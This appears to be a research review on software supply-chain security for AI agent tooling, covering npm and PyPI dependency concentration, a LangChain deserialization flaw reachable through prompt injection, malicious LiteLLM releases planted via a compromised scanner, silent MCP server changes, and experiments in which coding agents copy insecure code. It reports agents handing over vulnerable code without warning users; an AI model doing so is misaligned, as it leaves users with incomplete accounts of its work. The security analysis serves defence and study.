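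### How far one package can reach

Zimmermann and colleagues studied the 676,539 packages on npm as of April 2018. The five packages with the most direct and transitive dependents each had between 134,774 and 166,086 of them, or 20% to 25% of the registry. The average package had 2.8 direct dependencies, but installing it meant trusting about 80 packages.

The researchers also measured how many packages each maintainer could affect. Anyone with publishing rights to a package can release a new version, so someone who steals a maintainer's account can reach everything that depends on that maintainer's packages. In 2018, 391 maintainers could each affect more than 10,000 packages. To find out how few accounts an attacker would need to reach more than half of npm, the researchers repeatedly picked the maintainer who would add the most packages to the total. Twenty of the 199,327 maintainers were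 enough.

This measures what an attacker could do. The attacker would have to take over all 20 accounts, and projects with lock files would not install the malicious releases until they updated. The averages also hide large differences. The 10,000 most popular packages relied on about 20 maintainers each on average, but only about 30% relied on more than ten. A small group that relied on more than a hundred raised the average.

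Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026), in *Original Sin of npm*, took a random sample of 1,077,946 packages from a 2023 list of everything on npm. They worked out which versions of other packages each would install and checked those versions against public vulnerability databases. They found that 21.6% of the sampled packages would install at least one version with a known flaw. Zimmermann and colleagues had found that up to 40% of npm packages relied on vulnerable code, but they counted flaws that had no fix at the time. Robinson and colleagues also counted flaws that persisted because a project installed an old version, so the two percentages don't show that npm became safer.

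Robinson and colleagues found 2,150,104 instances of a vulnerability in a package's dependencies, and 23 CVEs accounted for half of them. Repairing the 20 most common CVEs would remove 47% of the instances, but only 16% of the affected packages would then be free of known flaws, because most had other flaws. The count includes flaws in code that a program installs but never runs.

Python projects typically have fewer dependencies than npm projects. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) compared 50 popular projects from each of ten registries. Projects on PyPI, the main Python registry, averaged 4.2 direct and 6.1 transitive dependencies, while those on npm averaged 30.9 and 52.8. The npm figures include packages that only a project's developers need, such as testing tools, so the difference for users is probably smaller.

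PyPI is still highly concentrated. Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, gave packages a score from 0 to 10 for recent maintenance. They then calculated how much each package could affect the registry if its score rose to 10 or fell to 0:

impact of a package = change in its score × number of packages that depend on it, including itself

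Of 718,750 PyPI packages, 730 (0.1%) accounted for about 80% of the total impact. This share is so small partly because PyPI has many packages that nobody else uses. The model is about maintenance, but a security flaw would spread through the same dependencies.

Tsakpinis and colleagues classified 311 of the 730 packages (42.6%) as having a single maintainer because their repositories belonged to personal accounts, so some may have several regular contributors. Even so, an attacker might need to take over only one account to publish a malicious version of a package that thousands of others install.

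### Shared languages and shared packages

The best-known figure on shared dependencies among agent tools measures only which programming languages the tools are written in. In *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected entries from six online marketplaces and kept 8,060 valid MCP servers. They found that just over 93% were written in JavaScript (55.0%) or Python (38.3%), and called this a "supply-chain monoculture" because a flaw in a popular package could affect thousands of servers.

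Two Python programs may have no packages in common, since PyPI offers more than 700,000, so the language figures only set an upper limit on a flaw's direct reach. For example, a flaw in an npm package could directly affect at most the 55% of servers written in JavaScript, and the real share depends on how many of them install the package.

Guo and colleagues also counted the packages that the servers declared, which is better evidence. Many Python servers used pydantic and many TypeScript servers used zod, both of which check that data has the expected form. Java servers overwhelmingly used Spring, a web application framework that had a serious remote code execution flaw in 2022. This is the clearest monoculture in the study, but only 126 of the 8,060 servers were written in Java. Counting declared packages would miss any that the servers shared only as transitive dependencies.

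The closest thing to a direct count of shared dependencies in agent frameworks and scaffolds is Barbaste and colleagues' finding about LiteLLM. The official MCP SDKs are another obvious shared dependency. Open-source frameworks publish their package lists, so a researcher could make a fuller count without much difficulty by comparing the lock files, but no one seems to have done this for the main frameworks.

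### A flaw in LangChain's core package

LangChain consists of several packages, and the others depend on one called langchain-core. A project that lists only LangChain as a dependency therefore also gets langchain-core, as a transitive dependency. On December 4, 2025, Yarden Porat, a researcher at the security company Cyata, reported a flaw in langchain-core with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

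The Hacker News' *Critical LangChain Core Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw in how LangChain saves objects as text and rebuilds them later. LangChain marks its own objects with a reserved label so it knows which ones to rebuild, but it did not check whether ordinary data already contained that label. An attacker could insert the label through prompt injection, among other ways, because the saved data could include parts of a model's reply. LangChain would then treat the data as one of its own objects, which might let the attacker obtain passwords and keys stored on the machine, or possibly run code.

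The LangChain flaw is unsafe deserialization, the same type of weakness as ShadowMQ, but LangChain did not use pickle. The mistake was in its own rules for turning text back into objects, so a safer file format would not have prevented it.

The maintainers fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. They also made the default settings stricter, so LangChain rebuilds only permitted types of object and loads secrets from the machine only if the developer asks for them. *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), the record of the flaw from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, was online by December 23 and lists both fixed versions, so the fix came at most 19 days after Porat's report. The flaw had existed for much longer, since it affected every release before 0.3.81.

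LangChain's JavaScript version had a similar flaw, which received its own CVE. The developers had apparently carried the design over from one language to the other, and fixing the Python package did not protect JavaScript programs. In all, the maintainers published six corrected releases, because they supported both older and newer versions of three packages.

The flaw affected only programs that saved and reloaded data an outsider could influence, so fewer programs must have been vulnerable than had installed the package.

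### Malicious releases of LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets a program call models from many companies through one interface, so it often handles the access keys for all of them. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. Both contained code that stole passwords and keys and could download more malware.

In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, traced the attack to another dependency. LiteLLM's automated release system ran Trivy, a security scanner, without pinning its version. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM ran it in the same environment that held the credentials for publishing on PyPI, so the altered scanner gave the attackers those credentials. They did not have to change LiteLLM's public source code, so reading the main branch on GitHub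 would not have revealed the attack.

Attackers usually publish malware on PyPI as new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones, but in this case they added it to packages that people already used (PyPI, 2026). The malware also collected credentials from developers' machines, and the attackers could use those credentials to compromise more packages.

Accounts of how long the malicious versions were available differ:

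- **Dholakia and Jaff:** about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, with both versions deleted by 16:00 UTC.
- **Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026):** at least two hours.
- **Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026):** about three hours, until roughly 13:38 UTC.

Snyk and Sonatype both sell software security products, but neither gains much from overstating the exposure by an hour or two, while LiteLLM had an obvious interest in reporting a short one. The length of the exposure affects any estimate of the damage. Snyk puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 3.4 million a day, or about 95,000 in 40 minutes and 425,000 in three hours. Both numbers probably overstate how many machines were infected, because many downloads are repeats and some projects had pinned an older version.

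OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the attack exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, the automated systems that build and release programs. Corgea (2026), a software security company, cautions that these figures are reconstructions of who was exposed, and that attackers did not necessarily use every stolen credential. Many of the organisations had probably been exposed earlier, through Trivy.

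Users could return to version 1.82.6 immediately, and LiteLLM published a clean version, 1.83.0, on March 30. Anyone who had installed the malware also had to replace every password and key it could have read, because stolen ones could still be used after the malware was removed.

The company rebuilt its release system after the attack, but LiteLLM (2026) reports that on October 21, 2026, the system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. The digital signature, which lets users check that a release came from the project, was genuine. The company withdrew the release the same day.

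### When to install a new version

LangChain's flaw was an accident, whereas someone planted the malware in LiteLLM, and users had to respond in opposite ways.

| | LangChain | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | All before 0.3.81, and 1.0.0 to 1.2.4 | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Time to repair or removal | At most 19 days after the report | 40 minutes to three hours after upload | Same day |
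| What protected users | Installing a newer version | Staying on an older version | Staying on an older version |

Robinson and colleagues advise developers to accept new minor releases automatically instead of pinning one version, which is reasonable for accidental flaws. In their data, the median time from a package's first vulnerable release to the fix was four years and eleven months. For 83% of flaws, a fix was available before the public announcement, so a project that updated regularly would often have had the fix before most people knew of the flaw.

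The LiteLLM attacks show the danger of that advice. In March, the company's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was not affected by the malware because its dependencies were pinned, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). In October, the malicious release also reached the image registries, so anyone who automatically downloaded the newest image could have received it.

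Dholakia and Jaff planned to combine pinning with a waiting period before installing any new version. Robinson and colleagues also warn against upgrading immediately, because a new release may not have had enough security review. Combining pinning with a wait is probably the best compromise. Waiting three days would have avoided both sets of malicious releases, and it adds little to an exposure that has already lasted years. The exception is a fix for a flaw that has just become public, since attackers can read the announcement too.

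Waiting works only if someone examines the new release in the meantime. According to Trend Micro, people discovered the March malware because a bug made it start copies of itself until it crashed the machine. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for much longer than three days. Sonatype reports that its automated tools flagged the releases within seconds, but a project that relied on PyPI alone would not have had this protection.

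A project can also avoid a dependency altogether. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the official Python package from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on that attack explains that LiteLLM was safe because it sends requests to Mistral's service directly and does not install the package. The drawback is that LiteLLM's developers have to write and maintain the code for those requests themselves.

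### Servers that change under the same name

A developer can pin a package to a specific version because the registry keeps each one. For a remote MCP server, the client stores only a name and an address, and the operator can change the server's software at any time.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry as of August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 that had published more than one. In 51.1% of the 8,900, the operator had changed the server's description, packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed.

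The 40.6% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because Kraishan counted every rewritten description as a silent change, even if the operator had only corrected a spelling mistake. A rarer but more worrying change occurred in 370 cases (4.2%), where the server moved to a different host while keeping its name, and the protocol did not notify clients that had already installed it. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but a client could not tell them from a takeover.

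Even these figures leave out the changes that affect an agent most, because the registry does not record the definitions of a server's tools. An operator can change what a tool does without the change appearing in the registry.

Servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity finding in Kraishan's security scan. He suggests that careless development causes both. Size could also explain the link, since servers with more code had more findings and may also change more often. His comparison did not adjust for size. Only 56% of the scanner findings he checked by hand were real.

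Kraishan also searched the code of 14,353 servers for unpinned dependencies and found them in only 2.96%, or 2.75% after allowing for the scanner's errors. The other 97% had not necessarily pinned exact versions, because the scanner mainly looked for packages with no version limit at all. A server that accepted any release after 2.0 could pass, yet it could have installed a malicious release like LiteLLM's as soon as it appeared.

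Kraishan recommends that clients record a remote server's host when the user first approves it and ask for approval again if the host changes. This would catch the 370 moves without any change to the registry, but it would not catch an operator or attacker who alters the software on the same host.

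## Experiments on what people and coding agents copy

Comparisons of published code rarely show why two files match, so researchers also run controlled experiments. Fischer and colleagues relied on one such experiment on Android developers in their argument about Stack Overflow. In 2026, other researchers ran similar experiments on coding agents.

### Android developers with different sources of help

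The Android experiment first appeared in 2016 in *You Get Where You're Looking for*, and Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) described it again in a magazine article. They gave 54 people with some Android experience an unfinished app for recording how long its user spent in different places. One group could consult only the official Android documentation, a second only Stack Overflow, a third only two programming books, and a fourth any source.

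Each participant had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks:

- Make the app's connection to its server secure, although the server's certificate had the wrong name on it.
- Let the developer's other apps use one of this app's services.
- Store the user's login name and password on the phone.
- Make a button dial a support number.

Every task had at least one secure and one insecure solution, and both kinds worked. For example, a participant could store the password where only the app could read it or where other apps could too. The instructions did not mention security.

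| Group | Working solutions | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow only | 35 (67% of tasks) | 18 | 51% |
| Books only | 37 (66%) | 27 | 73% |
| Free choice | 29 (just over half) | 19 | 66% |
| Official documentation only | 21 (40%) | 18 | 86% |

The Stack Overflow group solved significantly more tasks than the documentation group, but a significantly smaller share of its solutions were secure. The two groups produced the same number of solutions that were both working and secure, so the Stack Overflow group's lead came entirely from insecure code. The group with books did best overall, although only one person in the free-choice group opened a book.

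The free-choice group visited more pages of official documentation than of Stack Overflow, but as time ran out they often pasted in a Stack Overflow snippet. Participants opened 41 relevant Stack Overflow threads, 20 of which had ready-to-use code. In ten of those, all the code was insecure, and only three of the ten included an explanation of the danger. Some participants already knew about the danger, including one who said "I know this is a very bad idea" and used the snippet anyway.

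Because the researchers chose who used which source, the difference in security is much better evidence that the source affects security than a match between code in an app and code on a website. Copying may not account for the whole difference, since the groups also read different explanations. Most participants were students, and all had short deadlines. Professional programmers solved more tasks than the others, but their solutions were about equally secure (69% against 66% on average).

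### Early tests on code completion

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, ran a comparable test on GitHub Copilot, which then completed code at the programmer's cursor. They asked for a function that removes an email address from a database and checked the suggestions for SQL injection. Six of 25 suggestions were vulnerable. When they added a secure database function to the same file, none of 18 was vulnerable, and when they added an insecure one, 17 of 18 were. Asking for the code "in a secure manner" did not help, as 10 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable.

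This was a large effect, but all the suggestions were for one function and one type of weakness, and the researchers had given the model the example directly. Newer editors collect examples automatically from files the programmer has recently viewed and from past edits, including undone ones. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Tab, Tab, Bug*, found that insecure code from these sources could reappear in the editor's next suggestion. In some of their test scenarios, more than 70% of suggestions were exploitable. They also surveyed 385 people, 241 of them professional developers, and only 12.3% reported explicitly checking the security of the editor's suggestions.

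### The same task beside different code

A coding agent chooses which files to open. Suppose the library already runs separate web services for loans and room bookings, and the developer asks an agent to add one for requests from other libraries. The new service does not need any code from the old ones, but if the old services store passwords without protection, the agent may do the same in the new one.

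In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave agents the same task several times, changing only how secure the existing code was.

In one part of the study, agents had to write 24 new web applications from descriptions, each in four programming languages, which made 96 tasks. The researchers placed up to five finished applications in neighbouring folders. Each neighbour had two working versions, one secure and one with flaws such as SQL injection or badly protected passwords, and shared at least one possible type of weakness with the new application. For comparison, the agents also did every task with no neighbours.

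The researchers then tested whether each new application worked and attacked it with prepared exploits. They reported a single figure:

pass-and-secure rate = programs that work and withstand every attack ÷ all programs written

If 70 of an agent's 100 programs work and 40 of those also withstand the attacks, its rate is 40%. A program that refuses every request would withstand most attacks but fail the functional tests, so it would not count toward the rate. By this measure, the Stack Overflow and documentation groups in the Android experiment did about equally well.

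The other part of the study used real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the smart card software OpenSC. The researchers chose 20 places where a project had once had a memory-safety flaw, meaning that the program could read or write outside the memory set aside for it. They removed the code there and asked the agent to write it again from a description that did not mention the flaw. Each project had similar code elsewhere, most of it either secure or insecure. The researchers kept the original project as one version and rewrote the similar code to make the opposite version, which gave 20 pairs of tasks. Here a program passed if the project could still be built and the input that had triggered the original flaw no longer triggered it.

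GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did both the web tasks and the C and C++ tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September 2026, did only the C and C++ tasks. The Claude models and GLM ran in Claude Code, and the GPT models ran in Codex. Agents had three attempts at each web task and five at each C or C++ task.

### A small effect in web applications and a large one in C and C++

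The table gives the change in the pass-and-secure rate for web applications, in percentage points, compared with having no neighbours.

| Model | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | about +2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about −3.5 | +9.0 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 |

The 3.4-point loss alone is weak evidence. Each agent wrote 288 programs under each condition, and chance could easily move its rate by three or four points. The average gap of 7.8 points between secure and insecure neighbours is more convincing, as is the way the effect varied with the number and type of neighbours. When the agents had instructions to follow the existing style, five neighbours had a larger effect than one, in both directions. Neighbours whose flaws could not occur in the new application made little consistent difference, so the agents were apparently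 copying particular patterns, not just becoming careless around bad code.

In the C and C++ projects, the rate was 35.4 points lower on average when the similar code was insecure. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 points across the five models, with GPT-5.6 Sol's rate falling the most, from 91% to 42%. In one OpenSC task, the agent had to build a file path by adding an identifier to the end of a folder's path, and another file in the project did nearly the same thing. When that file checked that the longer path would fit in memory, GPT-5.6 Sol included the check in its own code. It omitted the check when the researchers had removed it from the other file.

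Sun and colleagues suggest that the gap was larger here because the agents had to read the surrounding code to do the task, whereas they could ignore the neighbouring web applications. The choice of tasks probably also contributed. The researchers began with 804 flaws that someone had fixed by changing a single function, and a text search found similar code elsewhere in the project for 253 of them. They reviewed about 50 of these by hand and kept 20. If those 50 were typical, only about one flaw in eight would have qualified. The 35.4 points therefore apply to tasks where the repository contains closely similar code to follow, and the average across all of an agent's work would be much smaller.

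### A separate test with one bad example

Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) published a larger test in *A.S.E 2.0* the same month. They built 145 tasks from real CVEs in 51 projects and seven programming languages, removed the code that had contained each flaw, and had AI models write it again. Unlike the C and C++ part of the ETH study, their tests checked whether the new code worked as well as whether an attack succeeded.

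For 74 of these tasks, the project contained other code with the same weakness. Yu and colleagues first showed the models the project's relevant safeguards, such as a function that checks permissions. Adding one of the insecure examples raised the share of programs that worked but were open to attack by 6.3 percentage points. Irrelevant code of the same length raised it by only 0.6 points, so the cause was the example's content rather than the extra text.

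This supports the ETH finding on different tasks, though the effect is much smaller than 35.4 points. Yu and colleagues added one bad example and left the safeguards in view, whereas at least half of the similar code in the ETH study's insecure versions was insecure. The models' results also had less room to fall in Yu's tests, because only about a quarter of their programs were both working and secure even with all the relevant safeguards in view.

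Copying explains only part of the problem, because AI models also write many flaws without an insecure example to follow. In the study, Yu and colleagues classified the programs that worked but were open to attack. Only 19% resembled an insecure example the model had seen, and in 44% the model had not seen the safeguard it needed. These percentages are rough, because the automatic method used to classify the programs was right about 72% of the time for copied examples.

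Yu and colleagues also let coding agents explore the projects freely. The agents found the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of their runs, but found an insecure example in 43% to 51% of the runs where one existed. Much of this is due to how they searched, since 71% of the queries named something the code had to do and only 9% named anything to do with security. Such searches easily find insecure code that does a similar job, but they may miss the function that checks permissions, which can have a quite different name and be in another part of the project. When an agent had seen an insecure example, 61.6% of its programs worked but were open to attack, compared with 48.4% when it had not. Because the agents chose what to open, this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with the inserted example.

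### Instructions to follow the style, be careful or be secure

Developers often tell a coding agent to follow the conventions of the project. Sun and colleagues added this instruction to some tasks. In others, they told the agent to be careful with existing code and not to copy its bugs, or to follow best practices for security. These are the gaps between secure and insecure surroundings in the C and C++ projects:

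| Instruction | Gap across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the existing style | 39 to 55 points |
| Be careful with existing code, or follow security best practices | 11 to 32 points |

In web applications, the instruction to follow the existing style raised GLM 5.3's loss beside insecure neighbours from 4.5 to 9 points. It also increased the benefit of secure neighbours. The warning about existing bugs returned Claude Opus 5 to the rate it had with no neighbours, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat and did nothing for GPT-5.6 Sol. Secure neighbours helped less with the warning than with the style instruction. The agents seem to have responded to the warning by relying less on all the existing code, including the secure parts.

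The reminder about security helped but did not solve the problem. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol passed every C and C++ task when the similar code was secure. When the similar code was insecure, it passed 68%, up from 42% without the reminder. All three models also wrote much more secure web applications when there was no neighbouring code.

Other tests of such reminders have been less encouraging. In Yu's tests, a general security reminder raised the share of working and secure programs by only 1.3 percentage points, and some programs began to reject legitimate requests. *PRECEPT* (2026) gave Codex whole libraries of written security guidance. The researchers developed one library step by step on 88 programming tasks from real projects and reused another they had developed on separate security tests. None of the libraries made the code significantly more secure on 48 new tasks in other projects.

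The type of flaw may explain much of the disagreement. A model that already knows to check the length of a path may only need a reminder, but it cannot learn from general advice which of a hospital system's permissions lets someone change a patient's record. One of Yu's tasks involved that rule, which the model could find only in another file of the same project. About half of the 30 tasks that *PRECEPT* examined more closely also depended on the project's own rules. In a third of the 30, Codex never opened the guidance.

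### Recognising a flaw after writing it

Sun and colleagues took the C and C++ programs in which an agent had reproduced the flaw and asked the agent to review its code for bugs. In a separate copy of the conversation, they asked it to explain why it had written the code that way. They did this with GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

On review, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. In 76.5% of the explanations, they said they had followed other code in the project that had a similar flaw. Similarly, some participants in the Android experiment pasted a snippet while saying it was a bad idea.

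The agents' explanations do not prove what caused the flaw, because a model can give a plausible reason afterwards that had nothing to do with its choice. The better evidence is that the same agents produced the flaw much less often when the other code was secure. The researchers asked for reviews only of programs that had the flaw, so the review figure does not show how often an agent would report a flaw in sound code. An agent that raises many false alarms would be much less useful as a reviewer.

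The agents rarely warned users about the flaw without being asked. When they handed over a vulnerable program, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a warning in 11.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5 did in 5.9%, and the other three models never did. Sun and colleagues suggest adding a review after every task, which would add little overhead. However, they tested only whether the agents could name the flaw, and an agent that names a flaw may still repair it badly.

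### What the ETH experiment leaves out

The experiment is good evidence that insecure code causes agents to write more insecure code, because nothing else differed between the two versions of a task. Its numbers are harder to apply to ordinary projects. In each C and C++ pair, one version was the original project, and in the other the researchers rewrote the similar code to make it all secure or all insecure. In the web applications, the relevant code was always entirely secure or entirely insecure, whereas most real projects would have some of each. AI models also wrote the neighbouring web applications, and the researchers favoured versions that failed the most security tests.

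The 20 pairs came from only five C and C++ projects, and five attempts at the same task provide much less evidence than five different tasks would. In this part, "pass" meant only that the project could be built, so some of the programs that passed may not have worked correctly. The researchers also tried one known attack on each program, and a program that resisted it could have other flaws.

The models might have remembered the original code, since all five projects are public. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the original source in half of its runs, but the researchers had cut off network access. Memory could have raised or lowered the overall rates, but it cannot easily explain the gap between the two versions of each task, because the models could remember the same code in both.

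Each test also took place within a single repository. The results show how a flaw might spread from one part of a project to another, as may have happened in SGLang, where pickle kept appearing in separate modules. A flaw could also pass between projects if a developer forks or copies a repository and has an agent extend it. The new code might only loosely resemble the old and would not credit its source, so a clone detector could miss it. The ETH researchers did not test this, and their figures do not measure how often flaws move between projects.

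### Whether the flaws accumulate

Sun and colleagues infer that each copied flaw becomes an example for the next one, so a project's security may get steadily worse as agents add code. They raise this as a concern and acknowledge that they studied only one step of the process.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed 9% of the C and C++ tasks when the similar code was secure and 58% when it was insecure. Suppose that every failure is a flaw, and that the similar code was entirely secure in one version and entirely insecure in the other. The second assumption is only approximate, because an original project could contain both kinds. If the rate rises evenly between these two points, then:

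chance that new code is insecure = 9% + 49% × insecure share of similar code

In a project with no insecure code, 9% of new code would be insecure, so the insecure share would rise. In a project where half the similar code was insecure, 33.5% of new code would be insecure, which is less than half, so each addition would lower the share on average. Both projects would eventually settle at about 18% insecure code.

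Under these assumptions, the researchers are right about clean projects but wrong that a single careless contributor could set the standard for all later contributors. The number of flaws would keep growing because the calculation includes no repairs, but the insecure share would not. The outcome would be much worse if one bad example did nearly as much harm as ten. The C and C++ tasks can't show whether it does, because they compared only two versions of each project. A test with, say, one insecure example among nine secure ones would help answer this.

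Studies with more steps are consistent with the researchers' concern, but they measure other things. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite each of ten secure pieces of C and Java code ten times in a row, under four kinds of instruction. The average number of flaws rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 6.2 in the last three, and critical flaws had increased by 37.6% after five rounds. Requests for new features led to 158 flaws and requests for better security to 38. The flaws were not copied from neighbouring code, because there was no repository. The code became more complicated with each rewrite, and more complicated code had more flaws. GPT-4o is also much older than the models in the ETH study, and no person reviewed the code between rounds.

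*EvoCode-Bench* (2026) gave agents a series of requests in one project and measured whether their code worked, not whether it was secure. In 57% of the failures, the agents could complete the step starting from a correct version of the project, but not from their own earlier work. This share was above 80% in the later steps. An agent's earlier mistakes can make its later work worse, and security mistakes may do the same.

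Evidence from published projects is less direct. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tracked AI-written code in 1,000 popular GitHub repositories and reports that AI-introduced flaws lasted longer and spread to more files and repositories when people reviewed the code superficially. Projects with poor review probably have other poor practices too, so superficial review may not be the only cause.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) scans code before and after commits by five AI coding assistants in more than 6,000 repositories, and tracks each new problem through to the latest version of the project. To test for accumulation, researchers could also count the similar flaws already in the project before each commit. If agents copy flaws in ordinary work as they did in the ETH experiment, projects with more old flaws of one type should gain more new ones of that type, even after controlling for project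 size and how carefully people review the code.

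## Whether different AI models write the same flaws

Coding agents can copy a flaw from nearby code, but they also introduce flaws when none of the code in their context is insecure. If many of those flaws come from patterns that AI models learned from similar training data, two developers who have never seen each other's code could still publish the same flaw.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this argument about AI-written code in general. For agents, it depends on four claims:

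1. AI models write much of the new code for scaffolds, MCP servers and other agent software.
2. Different models write similar code when they receive similar requests.
3. The similar code has similar flaws.
4. Reviewers leave most of those flaws in place.

If all four are true, separately written agents will become more alike, in their weaknesses as well as their features. Researchers call this homogenization. An attacker who found a flaw in one agent could then expect to find it in others, even if they shared no copied code or packages.

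### How much new code AI models write

Programmers on GitHub usually propose changes through pull requests, which others can review before the changes join the project. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), AI agents drafted more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. They drafted 110 million in September, about six times as many as in March. The share of code that AI wrote may differ, because a pull request may change one line or thousands, and people may rewrite the draft.

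Google said in April 2026 that 75% of its new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 1,149 professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

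The share is probably higher in agent software, because so much of it is new. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, searched for traces of coding agents, such as configuration files and commits credited to an agent. They estimate that 72% to 76% of 12,794 projects created after August 2025 had used a coding agent, compared with 26% to 33% of 127,670 older projects. Agents, MCP and agent skills were heavily over-represented among the new projects' topics, so developers evidently use coding agents to build tools for other agents.

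Robbes and colleagues probably missed some AI use. The median commit that looked human-written added 10 lines in the older projects and 29 in the new ones, and they think undetected agents are a likelier explanation than faster programmers. On the other hand, their sample may favour projects that use an agent, because it includes only projects with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, which a young project can reach more easily with an agent.

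Claude Code left traces in 6,443 of the new projects, or about half. This matters for homogenization because one model's habits could affect much of the code. But Claude Code can also run other companies' models, as it did with GLM 5.3 in the ETH experiment, so the traces do not show which model wrote the code.

Established AI developers show fewer signs of AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations and finds traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026, a figure it treats as a minimum. None of these studies counts AI-written code in agent frameworks separately.

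### Signs of AI in vulnerable MCP servers

The evidence closest to agents comes from *Hunt Them All*, in which two Trend Micro researchers, Oliveira and Fiser, searched more than 19,000 open-source repositories of MCP servers for flaws and signs of AI authorship. GitHub lists AI bots among a repository's contributors, but only if the developer allowed the bot to be credited. They therefore also searched the code for features they associate with AI models, such as a large number of try-catch blocks, which handle errors so that the program doesn't stop.

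| Sign | Share of repositories |
|---|---|
| Activity by an AI bot | 8.3% |
| More than ten try-catch blocks in one source file | 8.3% |
| The same, with the threshold lowered to five | 19% |
| Emoji in source code | 19.3% |
| Decorative boxes drawn with text characters | 23.6% |
| Imported packages that the code never uses | 50.3% |

From these signs, they estimated that AI had helped write at least 20% of the repositories. But people also write unused imports and put emoji in their code, and a careful developer can remove all of these signs from AI-written code. The file with the most defensive code came from converting an existing web interface into an MCP server, which an ordinary program can do without AI.

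Oliveira and Fiser used an agent based on Google's Gemini to read the code, and it flagged 17,558 possible flaws. A second pass by the same model reduced these to just over 15,000. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude then checked a random sample of 2,287 and kept 438. The researchers reviewed those by hand and confirmed 93, in 68 repositories. SQL injection was the most common type (26%), followed by remote code execution (22.5%) and path traversal (19%), which lets an outsider reach files beyond the intended folder.

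Of the 68 repositories, 42.6% showed signs of AI authorship, compared with an estimated 20% or more overall. If the overall share is 20%, repositories with these signs were about three times as likely as the others to have a confirmed flaw. If it is 30%, they were less than twice as likely. The two percentages may not be comparable, because the article does not state which signs, or how many, a repository needed to be included in the 42.6%.

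The other measure of AI authorship gives the opposite result. AI bots had been active in only two of the 68 repositories (3%), compared with 8.3% overall. Two repositories are too few to prove much, but if AI authorship caused the flaws, one would expect repositories that openly credit AI to have more of them.

Project size could also produce the correlation. Oliveira and Fiser sampled flagged flaws, not repositories, so a repository with many flagged flaws had more chances to be chosen. Larger repositories probably have more flagged flaws, and they have more files in which a sign of AI can appear. Inexperience is another possible cause, since beginners may rely more on AI and make more mistakes. Even in a repository that AI helped write, a person may have written the flawed line.

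They also estimate that the 19,000 repositories contain about 770 exploitable flaws, with a range of 600 to 1,650. They got 770 by multiplying the number of repositories by the 4.1% confirmation rate. But that rate is the share of flagged flaws that were confirmed, and just over 15,000 flaws were flagged, so the estimate should be about 610. The true number could be much higher, because the second agent may have discarded real flaws.

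The sweep therefore supports the claim that AI models write a good part of the code for MCP servers, but it provides little evidence about homogenization. Oliveira and Fiser did not compare the AI-written servers with one another or identify which models wrote them.

### Similar code from different models

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve models' solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. It measures the similarity of each pair of solutions with CodeBLEU, a score based on the code's wording, its syntax tree and how data moves through it, where 1 means identical. In C++, pairs from the same model averaged 0.76 and pairs from different models averaged 0.55. The gap was similar in the other languages.

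Changing the style of the prompt hardly affected the scores, even when the researchers asked for unconventional solutions. Two developers who use the same model may therefore get similar code even if they word their requests differently. The stronger models' code was less like the other models' code, perhaps because it handled unusual cases that the weaker models ignored.

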